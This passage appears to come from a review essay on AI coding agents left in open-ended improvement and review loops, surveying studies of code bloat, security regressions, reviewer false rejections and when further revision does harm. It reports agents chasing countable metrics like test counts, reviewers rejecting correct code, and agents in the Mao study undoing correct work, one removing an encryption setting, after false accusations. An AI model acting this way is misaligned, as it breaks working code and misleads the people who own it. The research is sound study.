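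So the third premise is true only in a weaker form. The codebase often contains enough context to rule out bad changes, and sometimes enough to identify the best one. How much context is missing varies by project, and the agent can't always tell how much that is. It could ask the owner, but usually nobody is available to answer when the loop runs overnight.

### What fills the gap

When customers' priorities aren't explicit, developers "fill in the blanks based on their own values", as the consultant Esther Derby puts it. A language model's nearest equivalent to those values is what it learned in training from a vast amount of public code and advice about code. It will therefore probably suggest what reviewers most often suggest, such as more error handling, more tests and shorter functions. These are reasonable guesses about what an average program needs, but they are mostly wasted work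 for a script that a developer will use once.

Another fallback is to improve something countable. Baudin explains Juran's distinction between true characteristics, which users want, and substitute characteristics, which people can measure. A pastry shop can't taste every cake it sells, so it checks the diameter and sugar content. A cake with half the usual sugar is certainly bad, but a cake with the right measurements may still taste awful. Function length and test count are substitute characteristics. They are useful to the extent that they predict what the owner cares about, but in Orlanski and colleagues' data, erosion hardly predicted whether the next feature would work.

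RepoClean provides some evidence that agents leave out goals nobody mentions. On the 40-task subset, Yuan and colleagues replaced the clean-up instruction with a general one, in which they told the agent that the repository wasn't working correctly and asked for a fix. Each cell gives the result with the clean-up instruction, then with the general one.

| Model | Obsolete lines deleted | Tasks solved |
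|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% → 37.2% | 15.0% → 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% → 32.7% | 20.0% → 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% → 21.8% | 10.0% → 5.0% |

Yuan and colleagues see this as a limit on agents' ability to clean up on their own initiative. But the general instruction also told the agents to avoid unrelated edits, so an agent that repaired the fault and left other old code in place was arguably following instructions. Either way, the agents deleted about half as much when the instruction no longer mentioned obsolete code. This result doesn't directly test the fourth premise, because "fix the problems" is a more definite request than "improve quality". An experiment that gave an agent an open-ended instruction 200 times in a row is a closer test.

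A programmer who asks a colleague to "take a look at this" rarely names a property or a standard. Such requests have worked for decades because the programmer and the colleague share the context that the request leaves out. A colleague on the finance team's project knows that the script runs at night, remembers the week when payments went in twice, and can ask whether the bank's format is about to change. A contractor who started that morning would lack most of that context, much like the agent, and would probably also recommend practices that had worked at their last company.

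Juran considered it dangerous for factory managers to define quality as conformance to a specification, because customers' needs change and specifications can lag behind. But he thought the definition was useful lower in the company, among people who often don't know what customers need. They need clearly defined responsibilities, and a specification is one way to provide them. An agent that starts each session with a blank memory is more like those workers than their managers.

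People also stop reviewing for reasons unrelated to the code, such as having other work to do or hearing a colleague complain about too many comments on variable names. Neither reason applies to an agent, so it continues for as long as the harness prompts it. The harness could stop it after three rounds, but that limit would be the same for a script that a developer uses once, which needed no review, and for one that accepts public uploads, which might still be unsafe after the third round.

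## What agents do when told only to improve the code

In *The highest quality codebase*, Gricha (December 2025) prompted an agent 200 times to improve the code quality of the same app. The app's TypeScript code grew from 20,160 lines to 84,185, and the number of tests rose from about 700 to 5,369, an average of 320 more lines and 23 more tests per round. The agent neglected the end-to-end tests.

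The agent seems to have defaulted to things that are easy to count. Unit tests are quick to add, because the agent can pick a function, write down what it returns and see the test pass within seconds. An end-to-end test has to start the whole app, and it may fail for reasons as trivial as a slow animation. In the to-do app, 50 more unit tests of `overdue` would raise the test count, but the "overdue" button might still do nothing when clicked. The growth doesn't prove that the agent was aiming at these numbers, though, because adding error handling everywhere to make the app safer would also produce thousands of lines.

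I think this prompt was bound to fail, because it called for improvements 200 times and never included the option of leaving the code alone, so the agent kept making changes. But a generate-and-review loop uses the same kind of prompt. The to-do app's harness triggers a review after every third feature, whether or not the code needs one.

The experiment was partly a joke, and it was a single run on one app. It shows that a codebase can quadruple in size when an agent is told only to improve it, but not how often that would happen or whether the first few rounds, which are all that most projects would run, did more good than harm.

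A commenter on the forum Hacker News, discussing the experiment, described a similar problem with single requests. Claude often found the cause of an error faster than the commenter could when given the error message, but it struggled to suggest more than a simple static analyzer would when asked whether anything could be improved. It once recommended a library that the commenter had already considered and rejected. When the commenter explained why, Claude understood the problem and wrote it up. Claude could assess the library once it had the missing fact, which the open-ended question hadn't included.

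### One short program, rewritten four times

In January 2025, a data scientist ran a much smaller trial whose changes can be followed one by one. The task was to take a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000, find those whose digits add up to 30, and return the difference between the largest and the smallest of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a correct Python program that ran in 657 milliseconds. The data scientist then sent the prompt "write better code" four times and timed each new version.

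In a separate conversation, the instructions defined the goal as the most efficient algorithm, parallel processing where appropriate, and no code beyond what the problem required. The first few follow-ups each said that the code still wasn't fully optimised, and the first also announced a $100 fine. The speeds below are relative to the original program.

| Version | After "write better code" | With the goal defined |
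|---|---|---|
| First | 1× | 59× |
| Second | 2.7× | 9.1×, wrong digit sums |
| Third | 5.1× | 65×, wrong digit sums |
| Fourth | 4.1× | 100×, wrong digit sums |
| Fifth | 100× | 95× |

The data scientist had to repair several of these versions by hand before they would run.

The vague prompt eventually produced a very fast program. The fourth version added no significant new ideas and ran slower than the third, but the fifth used numba, which compiles Python into machine code. It also added what Claude called "enterprise-level features", including logging for a monitoring system, an orderly shutdown procedure and a decorated table of results. The data scientist had wanted only a better algorithm and decided that "better" was far too open-ended.

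When the prompt defined the goal, the model's first attempt achieved most of the speedup with much less code. But its next version mistakenly added up each number's digits in base 16 instead of base 10. It would give 16 a digit sum of 1 instead of 7, because 16 is written as "10" in base 16. A one-line unit test would have caught this, but the follow-up prompts mentioned only speed, and the model had no way to run the code.

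Two versions later, Claude responded that the program had reached the "theoretical minimum time complexity" for the problem. The narrow, definite goal had helped a lot and given Claude a stopping point, but it didn't cover the correctness of the digit sums, which were still wrong. When the data scientist asked Claude to fix them, it replaced only the faulty part. The evidence is one problem and two conversations with a model from 2024, so the exact speeds matter less than the kind of mistake.

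### When the changes die down

A newer model, given a different instruction, behaved more sensibly. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) took 230 Java files from a collection of textbook algorithms and asked GPT-5.1 five times to "refactor this code for improved readability". They chose files that already followed good practice, so an ideal reviewer would have changed little.

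GPT-5.1 was given good code but left only 45% of the lines unchanged in the first round. It then changed less of its own version each time, leaving 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% of the lines unchanged in the next four rounds. The average file grew from 58 lines of code to 73, mostly in the early rounds, and the number of methods (Java's name for functions inside a class) rose from about three to about six.

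Peitek and colleagues also made two damaged copies of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. After five rounds, the copies had about as many lines of code and methods as the refactored originals. GPT-5.1 seems to move code towards a house style, whatever the code looked like at first. This is fairly direct evidence that a model falls back on defaults from its training when an instruction doesn't specify what is needed.

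The house style may not suit the people who maintain the code. For example, GPT-5.1 removed nearly all inline comments. A comment in the payment-import script might explain that the bank sometimes sends the same file twice. Deleting that comment would break no test, but the next maintainer might then remove the check for duplicates. Each round of refactoring also broke a small share of the programs.

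Asking the model to improve a more specific property didn't always make its changes taper off. When Peitek and colleagues told it to pay special attention to the names of variables and functions, it changed names in about a fifth of the lines in each round, even the later ones. The corresponding prompt about comments led to large changes at first and then much smaller ones. Neither prompt gave a standard for the property it named. A variable nearly always has another reasonable name, so the model could keep renaming it.

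*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested vague prompts on 50 data-science coding problems. Four models revised their answers 11 times each, with instructions such as "improve it" or "make it better". Claude Sonnet 4's code grew more than 40-fold, and code from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, grew 34-fold. The better models passed the most tests on their first answer, and their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth.

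That collapse probably wouldn't happen in a real coding loop. After the first turn, the models were given only their last answer and the instruction to improve it. Without the original problem, a model can easily change the result that the tests check for, whereas a coding agent can reread its feature list and run its tests. The growth is harder to explain this way, because GPT-5.1 was also given only the latest version of each file and added just 15 lines.

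The difference could come from the models or the tasks, but the instruction is also a plausible explanation. A request for readable code gives a model little reason to add a monitoring system, while "improve it" allows almost any change. Asking for a specific property, such as readability, can rule out some unwanted changes even without a standard for judging it.

### Security over ten rounds

A change that lets strangers read an app's database is much more serious than extra helper functions, which users may not notice. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten security-sensitive programs in C and Java that had passed static analyzers and expert review. They had GPT-4o revise each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction. One kind was vague, such as "make this code better", and the others asked for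 more features, more speed or better security. After each round, they checked for vulnerabilities with the same combination of tools and manual review.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 24 small Python and Java programs, each with its own tests. In 43.7% of 96 runs, the static analyzer Semgrep found more vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's program after ten rounds than at the start.

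| Instruction | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues | Runs that ended worse in Chen and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| Improve the code, unspecified | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

In both experiments, asking for features did the most damage, asking for security did the least, and the vague instruction fell in between. A specific goal therefore does not by itself prevent damage. A request for speed, for example, can lead the model to remove a safety check that takes time. In one of Shukla and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o's first round of optimisation removed a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing outside its allotted memory.

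Under the vague prompt, GPT-4o removed a database function's protection against malicious input over several rounds. The original function kept users' input separate from the database command, so nothing a user typed could change what the command did. In round two, GPT-4o simplified the function and removed that separation. By round four, the function was building commands by joining pieces of text, which can let attackers insert their own commands. A test that searched for an ordinary name would probably have passed in every round.

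GPT-4o introduced vulnerabilities even when prompted to improve security. It often replaced standard encryption functions with its own versions, or added layers of encryption and validation that didn't fit together. It had a specific goal, but nothing checked whether its changes made the code more secure.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary code. Shukla and colleagues started with programs that had no known vulnerabilities, so the count could only go up. New features can also introduce mistakes no matter who writes them, and neither experiment measured how many vulnerabilities human programmers would have added. The four rates in Chen and colleagues' breakdown average 41.0%, not 43.7%, even though each instruction should cover the same number of runs. Small differences between those rates therefore mean little.

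GPT-4o is also a model from 2024. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with newer models and found that 10.5% of runs ended worse with GPT-5-nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. These figures count only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, whereas the 43.7% for GPT-4o includes minor ones, so the results don't show how much of the drop comes from better models.

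They also had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code for reliability problems, such as unfinished functions. It found more problems at the end of the ten rounds of revision than at the start in 42.5% to 52.5% of runs, depending on which model revised the code. The average number of problems rose only for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by slightly less than one per program. It fell slightly for GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3, so some of their programs must have improved. The results therefore don't show a steady decline in reliability.

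One possible safeguard is to reject any change that adds a warning from the static analyzer, Semgrep. With GPT-5-nano, this prevented any increase in the problems Semgrep could detect. But Claude Opus 4.5 found that hidden security problems had increased in 20.8% of runs, compared with 12.5% without the safeguard. Such problems can arise when a model deletes protective code. In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model removed a function called `validate_user_input`. Semgrep reported nothing because the remaining code contained no pattern it recognised as dangerous.

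The total amount of code changed was almost the same with and without the safeguard, so Chen and colleagues' data don't support their suggestion that passing the scan encouraged the model to attempt larger rewrites. If each method covered the same 96 runs, the difference between methods is also only eight runs, which could be chance. The deleted function is still a good example of what a static analyzer can miss.

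### Repairs with a checker

A loop with specific errors to fix can still do damage. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied Terraform files, which describe the servers, storage and permissions that a company wants from a cloud provider. A program called Checkov tested each file against a list of security rules, and a model from 2024, either Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large, had up to five attempts to fix the failures.

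In 13.8% of 5,968 runs, a repair caused at least one security check to fail after it had passed. On a stricter count, the figure was 3.3%. The counts differ because one check can apply to several parts of a file. Agyekum and Santos consider 3.3% the more defensible estimate and say most of the other cases come from how the checks are counted. But the strict count can miss real security losses. If a file describes two encrypted storage areas and the model removes encryption from one, the strict count excludes the change because the check still passes for the other.

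The average share of checks passed still rose from 73.2% to 82.6% over the five repairs, even though files left the loop once they passed everything. The repairs that broke something changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the rest. Most often, the model had reorganised the file while fixing an error and dropped a setting. About 37% of the lost checks passed again later in the same run, usually after the next repair. Checkov could report what the model had broken, which a prompt like "make this code better" would not do.

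Agyekum and Santos call for repeating the experiment with newer models, which might reorganise less and keep more of what already works. The same caveat applies to the experiments with vague instructions. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, so the results don't reliably show how often today's best agents would make such mistakes.

### A loop told to find bugs

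The programmer Christoph Nakazawa had much better results with a narrower instruction: identify bugs and fix them. In *Modern Engineering Values*, Nakazawa describes running OpenAI's Codex in a loop with this instruction on Athena Crisis, a video game that Nakazawa had coded by hand before coding agents existed. Codex fixed 70 bugs, and Nakazawa reports that the game is now faster and more stable.

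This is a first-hand account of one project, and it doesn't include a count of wrong fixes or newly introduced bugs. But the value of 70 bug fixes in a working game is easier to judge than the value of 64,000 extra lines of code in Gricha's app.

A better model may be part of the explanation, since Nakazawa uses GPT-5.5, which came out after Gricha's experiment. But GPT-5.5 passed fewer of Orlanski and colleagues' checkpoints when they asked it for cleaner code, so the problem can still occur with this model. Nakazawa also finds that GPT-5.5 "overcomplicates things" on its highest reasoning setting, which suggests more reasoning doesn't reliably prevent over-engineering.

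Telling an agent to find bugs rules out a lot of pointless work, such as renaming variables in code that behaves correctly. But it gives the agent no stopping point, because there may always be another bug. Once real bugs become hard to find, the agent might start "fixing" behaviour the owner wants.

Confirming bugs with tests prevents some of this. Nakazawa makes the agent write a failing test before it changes any code to fix a bug. In Nakazawa's experience, models that skip this step often misidentify the problem, fix it incorrectly or test for something else. An agent can write a test for a bug it suspects, and if the test passes on the existing code, there is nothing to fix. It has no equivalent way to find out that it's wrong when it suspects a function is too long.

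I suspect this matters more than the narrowness of the instruction. The data scientist's prompt about speed was narrow too, but the program kept its wrong digit sums for three versions because nothing checked them. A failing test can also be based on a misreading, but Nakazawa, who knows how the game should behave and reviews most of the agent's code, could catch that kind of mistake.

Separating these explanations would require running one model on one codebase for the same number of rounds with different instructions. The agent could be told to improve quality, to fix bugs, or to fix bugs by starting each fix with a failing test. Hidden tests could then show how many bugs it fixed and introduced under each instruction.

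Even if the bug-finding loop performed better, it would leave some useful work undone. It would give the agent no reason to merge the to-do app's two date comparisons, because both work.

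## How often model reviewers are right

Nakazawa's agent had to confirm each suspected bug with a failing test. Without such a test, a review depends on the reviewer's judgement. The reviewer may fault correct code, which is a *false rejection*, or approve faulty code, which is a *false acceptance*. If tasks in the to-do app become overdue the day after their due date, a reviewer that faults `t.due < self.today` makes a false rejection, and one that approves `t.due <= self.today` makes a false acceptance.

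The false-rejection rate is the share of correct programs that a reviewer rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty programs that it approves. Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whether short Python programs met their written requirements. The models couldn't run the code. Each task had a correct version and a faulty one. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the code.

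The models rejected an average of 41.9% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 60.7% when they also had to explain the verdict and fix the code. The share of incorrect programs they accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. GPT-4o had the largest rise in false rejection, from 35.9% to 87.9% on one benchmark.

Jin and Chen sorted the models' reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2%, the stated reason was a logic error, often with no input given that would show the error. In another 14.1%, the model added a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style were rare, probably because the models were asked about the task's requirements.

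### The errors in the benchmark

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (November 2026), Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag used the same programs and prompts, added Java versions of some tasks, and checked whether the "correct" programs really were correct.

Some weren't, and the largest benchmark's tests couldn't have revealed it. They had roughly this form:

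```
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

Python runs the `assert` line only when something calls `check`, and nothing did. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 faulty ones. When Farrag called the tests, 26 of the 533 entries labeled correct failed. Those 533 entries covered only 91 tasks, so each program labeled correct appeared about six times, and a reviewer that rightly rejected a faulty one could be marked wrong several times.

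Other errors went undetected even when the tests ran. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The supposedly correct program returns 6 for an input of 7, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. Farrag took every "correct" program that at least one reviewer had rejected under the third prompt and looked for valid inputs on which it failed. This check and others found 79 faulty programs that had passed the first audit. This check added 39 of them, and a reviewer had already identified the defect in 29 of those.

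The table shows the share of "correct" programs that reviewers rejected, before and after these corrections:

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, after the first audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after the search for failing inputs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

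Asking for an explanation and a fix still raised the false rejection rate, by 5.4 points after the first audit and by 2.2 after the search. The wrong labels probably inflated Jin and Chen's figures, but they explain only part of the difference between the studies, because the largest drop, from 60.7% to 20.3%, occurs with the original labels. Newer models are a likely reason for that drop, but Farrag also used different settings, so he can't separate the causes.

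The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked hardest for faults in programs that reviewers had rejected. Farrag also counted as faulty 29 programs that fail only at a numeric limit, for example when a whole number grows too large for Java to store. Counting them as correct would raise the row's rates to 5.0% and 8.7%. Even on a benchmark of short functions, whether a program is correct can depend on how people will use it. A limit of about two billion is harmless in a function that counts to-do items, but it could matter in one that adds up a company's payments in cents.

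### What a rejection is worth

Farrag's reviewers approved only 1.0% of faulty programs when they gave just a verdict, and 0.8% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted fault. Of the fixes, 93.1% passed the task's tests, though only 85.1% did on the two strictest sets of tests. None of the reviewers judged its own code, so these figures don't measure any leniency towards a model's own work.

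Fixes for correct programs were much less reliable. Reviewers proposed 121 fixes for programs that were still considered correct after the search for failing inputs, and 35 of those fixes failed the tests or didn't run. An agent that applies such a fix without testing it can break a program that the reviewer was wrong to reject.

Some models rejected far fewer correct programs than others. With the labels from the first audit, GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4% of correct programs when it had to explain and fix, while GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Farrag also cites a benchmark of hardware designs in which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs. All but one of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. A team can therefore reduce false rejections by choosing its reviewer carefully.

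Giving the reviewer tools didn't guarantee better results. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, execute code while it reviewed 300 of the programs. Measured against the first audit's labels, as before, the agent accepted no faulty programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own fixed version of the program, which couldn't show whether the original had the fault it reported.

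Jin and Chen proposed a filter that runs both the original code and the proposed fix. The filter overturns the rejection if the original passes its tests and the fix fails. It also overturns the rejection if the original passes and behaves the same as the fix on a set of generated inputs, since the fix was then unnecessary. For Farrag's reviewers, the filter cut false rejection on the Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, while false acceptance rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

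### Why reviews become less useful as code improves

Even with these low error rates, many of a reviewer's complaints can be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty and the reviewer has to explain and fix. It catches 99.2% of the faulty programs, or about 9.9, and rejects 5.9% of the 90 correct ones, or about 5.3. About 65% of its 15.2 rejections are therefore correct.

In general:

```
share of rejections that are real
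    = p × (1 − a) / (p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × r)

p = share of programs that are faulty
a = false-acceptance rate (0.008)
r = false-rejection rate (0.059)
```

The result changes a great deal with the share of faulty programs:

| Faulty programs in 100 | Real faults flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 88% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% |
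| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15% |
| 0 | 0 | 5.9 | 0% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in every row, but it becomes less useful because there are fewer faults to find and more correct programs to reject by mistake. If it gives only a verdict, the share of real flags is somewhat higher, at 75% with ten faulty programs and 21% with one. This share also depends on the labels. With the rates from Farrag's first audit, only 41% of flags would be real when ten programs are faulty and the reviewer explains and fixes.

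A generate-and-review loop moves down this table as it runs, because its tests remove many of the faults before the first review and each successful repair removes more. The remaining faults are also ones that the tests and earlier reviews missed, so they are probably harder to find than the faults in these benchmarks. If so, the real share of useful complaints would fall even faster.

The same arithmetic makes "stop when the reviewer finds nothing" a poor rule. If a codebase had 100 flawless functions and the reviewer's errors were independent, the chance of it approving them all in one pass would be 0.941^100, or about 0.2%. In practice, its errors probably cluster in functions with ambiguous requirements, which would make a clean pass more likely. But a loop with this rule could still run long after the last fault is gone.

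### Reviewing changes without a full requirement

All of these reviewers checked short, self-contained programs against a written requirement. A real change usually comes with a description, but it rarely covers everything the developers intend. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how developers on 239 GitHub projects replied to comments from CodeRabbit, a widely used reviewing agent. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to, accepted 36.4% and passed 7.3% on to colleagues for discussion.

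That 56.3% covers only the 31,073 comments that got a reply, out of 332,693, so it isn't a false-rejection rate. Developers may have acted on many of the others, or never read them. Developers can also be wrong to dismiss a comment.

Lin and colleagues classed 42.0% of the rejected comments as valid but at odds with what the developer intended or preferred. For example, CodeRabbit recommended error handling for a function that fetched data from a server. The developer replied that none was intended "during this prototype phase". The agent correctly identified the missing error handling but didn't account for the developer's decision to leave it out.

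Most of the other rejected comments raised problems that didn't exist. CodeRabbit warned one developer that an app might load pages forever, but the server signalled when to stop. Lin and colleagues attribute 43.0% of these false alarms to a poor understanding of the system's design and behaviour, and 10.3% to code in other files. In 43.4%, the agent misread the code it was reviewing. Together with similar mistakes among the redundant and out-of-scope comments, these misreadings account for about a fifth of all rejections.

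From CodeRabbit's release in September 2023 to September 2025, the share of its comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. Among the rejected comments, fewer were invalid and more clashed with the developer's intentions. This is consistent with models getting better at analyzing code without getting more information about what developers want.

Developers rejected comments about how the code worked and comments about its structure, documentation or style at nearly the same rate (56.2% and 56.7%), but often for different reasons. Comments about how the code worked were more often invalid, while the others more often clashed with the developer's intentions. An open-ended quality instruction invites many comments of the second kind, and a reviewer can't make those more useful just by reading the code more carefully.

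Other studies of deployed reviewers report very different success rates. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) counted a comment by Copilot, Cursor or Codex as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or reported a fix. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) checked whether projects adopted the code that reviewing agents suggested.

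| Study | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person resolved the comment or reported a fix | 70.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopted the suggested code | 16.6% |

These rates can't all describe how often reviewers are right. A developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, so 70.7% is too high. Zhong and colleagues' measure is strict, since a developer may agree with a complaint but fix the problem another way. Their comparison with human reviewers is more useful. Projects adopted 56.5% of the code that human reviewers suggested. Human reviewers often know the project's plans, which may explain much of the gap between them and model reviewers, though developers can also ignore a program more easily than a colleague.

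According to Farrag, *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan et al., 2025) reports that industrial code review tools produced useful findings, but also faulty reviews and unnecessary edits.

These results suggest that much of the difficulty of reviewing quality may come from the missing requirement rather than the reviewer's lack of skill. Given a requirement, current models caught about 99% of the faults and wrongly rejected a few percent of correct programs. Without a full requirement, models often made valid comments that developers didn't want. But the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because real changes are longer than benchmark functions and depend on other files. Lin and colleagues' data are also more than a year old, so newer models may misread code less often. A fair test would give the same reviewer the same changes with and without a statement of what the developers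 intended.

### What agents do after a false alarm

An agent running overnight may act on a mistaken review comment that a person could dismiss. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reviewer breaks correct code when allowed to rewrite it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then each reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run anything. The researchers didn't say the draft was faulty, and they told the reviewer to return it unchanged if it was correct.

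| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5's reviews improved its own drafts overall but made Claude's worse. Part of the reason is that only 10 of Claude's drafts were faulty, while 106 were correct and could be broken. But GPT-5.5 also fixed a smaller share of Claude's faulty drafts than of its own, and broke a larger share of the correct ones. In one case, it replaced a working solution based on a sorted list with one that used a different data structure and failed. The reviewer had to return a complete program every time, which may have encouraged rewriting.

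An agent faces more pressure when someone tells it that its work is wrong. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this on 365 tasks in six domains, including coding. In one task, a billing program correctly splits totals into whole cents so that the parts always add up. A teammate then blames that code for wrong totals. The agent can't reach the system that holds the deciding facts, but the project's files contain good reasons for the existing code. The agent should keep the code and ask for evidence.

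Fourteen models running in Claude Code damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2%. These rates cover all six domains, so the rate for code alone could differ.

The agents often had the information they needed to leave the work alone. When someone blamed a website's security certificate for a fault, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate's setting would turn off encrypted connections, but it removed the setting anyway. Among the models that did damage least often, much of the damage came after the agent had cited evidence that its work was correct, so better fault-finding wouldn't have prevented it.

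Mao and colleagues told agents not to undo verified work without new evidence that they could check in the project. Nakazawa's failing test is evidence of this kind. With this rule, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, averaged over four harnesses. A program that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in to an unsupported claim lowered it to 10.8%. But every accusation in the experiment was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have done no damage. The experiment therefore can't show how many necessary repairs such a rule would prevent.

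## When another round of revision does harm

GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's drafts worse overall, partly because most of the drafts were already correct. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, describe the balance between repair and damage with three numbers:

- q is the chance that the code is correct now.
- a is the chance that a revision repairs the code if it is wrong.
- b is the chance that a revision breaks the code if it is correct.

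After a revision, the code is correct if it was wrong and the revision repaired it, or if it was correct and survived:

```
chance correct afterwards = (1 − q) × a + q × (1 − b)
change from before        = (1 − q) × a − q × b
```

Another round of revision doesn't change the probability that the code is correct when q = a / (a + b), and lowers it when q is higher.

Suppose a revision repairs 30% of wrong programs and breaks 5% of correct ones. The threshold is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. For 100 programs, one more round does this:

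| Correct before | Repaired | Broken | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| 86 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 85.9 |
| 96 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 92.4 |

The reviser is six times as likely to repair a wrong program as to break a correct one, but it still does harm in the last row.

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold and shows that repeated revision moves the share of correct programs towards it. In this example, each round closes 35% of the remaining gap, so a harness that always runs another round will end up near 86% correct, whether it started with 60 correct programs or 96.

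For a single program, q depends on the evidence available to the harness. A failing test brings q close to zero, so revising carries little risk. A passing test raises q, perhaps above the threshold. A more accurate reviewer gives a better estimate of q but doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on a and b.

### Measured thresholds

The threshold varies widely. The first two rows below use counts from Xiang and colleagues. The last two come from Wu and colleagues, who had a 3-billion-parameter model revise its answers to school maths problems.

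| Revision | a | b | Threshold | Correct before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 revises GPT-5.5's programs | 0.79 | 0.06 | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 revises Claude Opus 4.7's programs | 0.30 | 0.12 | 71% | 91% |
| Small model revises its maths answers | 0.42 | 0.02 | 95% | 74% |
| The same, from an altered copy of the problem | 0.32 | 0.79 | 29% | 70% |

In the last row, the researchers changed numbers or conditions in the copy of the problem that the reviser received. One problem involved a charge for every 10 minutes, and the model first answered $75, which was correct. The altered copy said every 17 minutes, so the model changed its answer to $40. The model that checked the answers had the original problem, but it approved the correct answer in only 4 of 8 votes and the wrong one in 6 of 8. A coding agent that works from a faulty summary of the requirements could make the same kind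 of mistake.

The formula somewhat overestimates accuracy in long loops because it treats a and b as constant. With constant values, five rounds of forced revision would have left about 94% of the maths answers correct in the ordinary setting and 29% in the altered one, but the actual figures were 87.5% and 11.6%. In the ordinary setting, accuracy probably fell short because the easy mistakes are corrected first, so a falls as the loop continues.

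The point at which another round does harm also depends on which tests define "correct". In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model fixed 17.0% of failing programs and broke 1.2% of passing ones, judged by public tests. Judged by private tests, it fixed 10.4% and broke 5.0%. At those rates, another round breaks more programs than it fixes once more than 93% of programs already pass the public tests, or more than 68% pass the private tests. A harness that relied on the public tests could therefore keep revising for too long.

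### Finding a correct program and losing it

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a harness keeps requiring revisions. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, revise each of 30 faulty Python functions three times, even if an earlier revision had already fixed it. Six versions of the experiment gave the model different information about its test results. They repeated each version five times, for 900 runs in total. A program counted as correct if it passed the visible tests and two hidden sets.

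| What the model saw before each revision | Correct after 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed results for the current code | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Only "pass" or "fail" for the current code | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Detailed results for the previous version | 68.7% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| No results | 68.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

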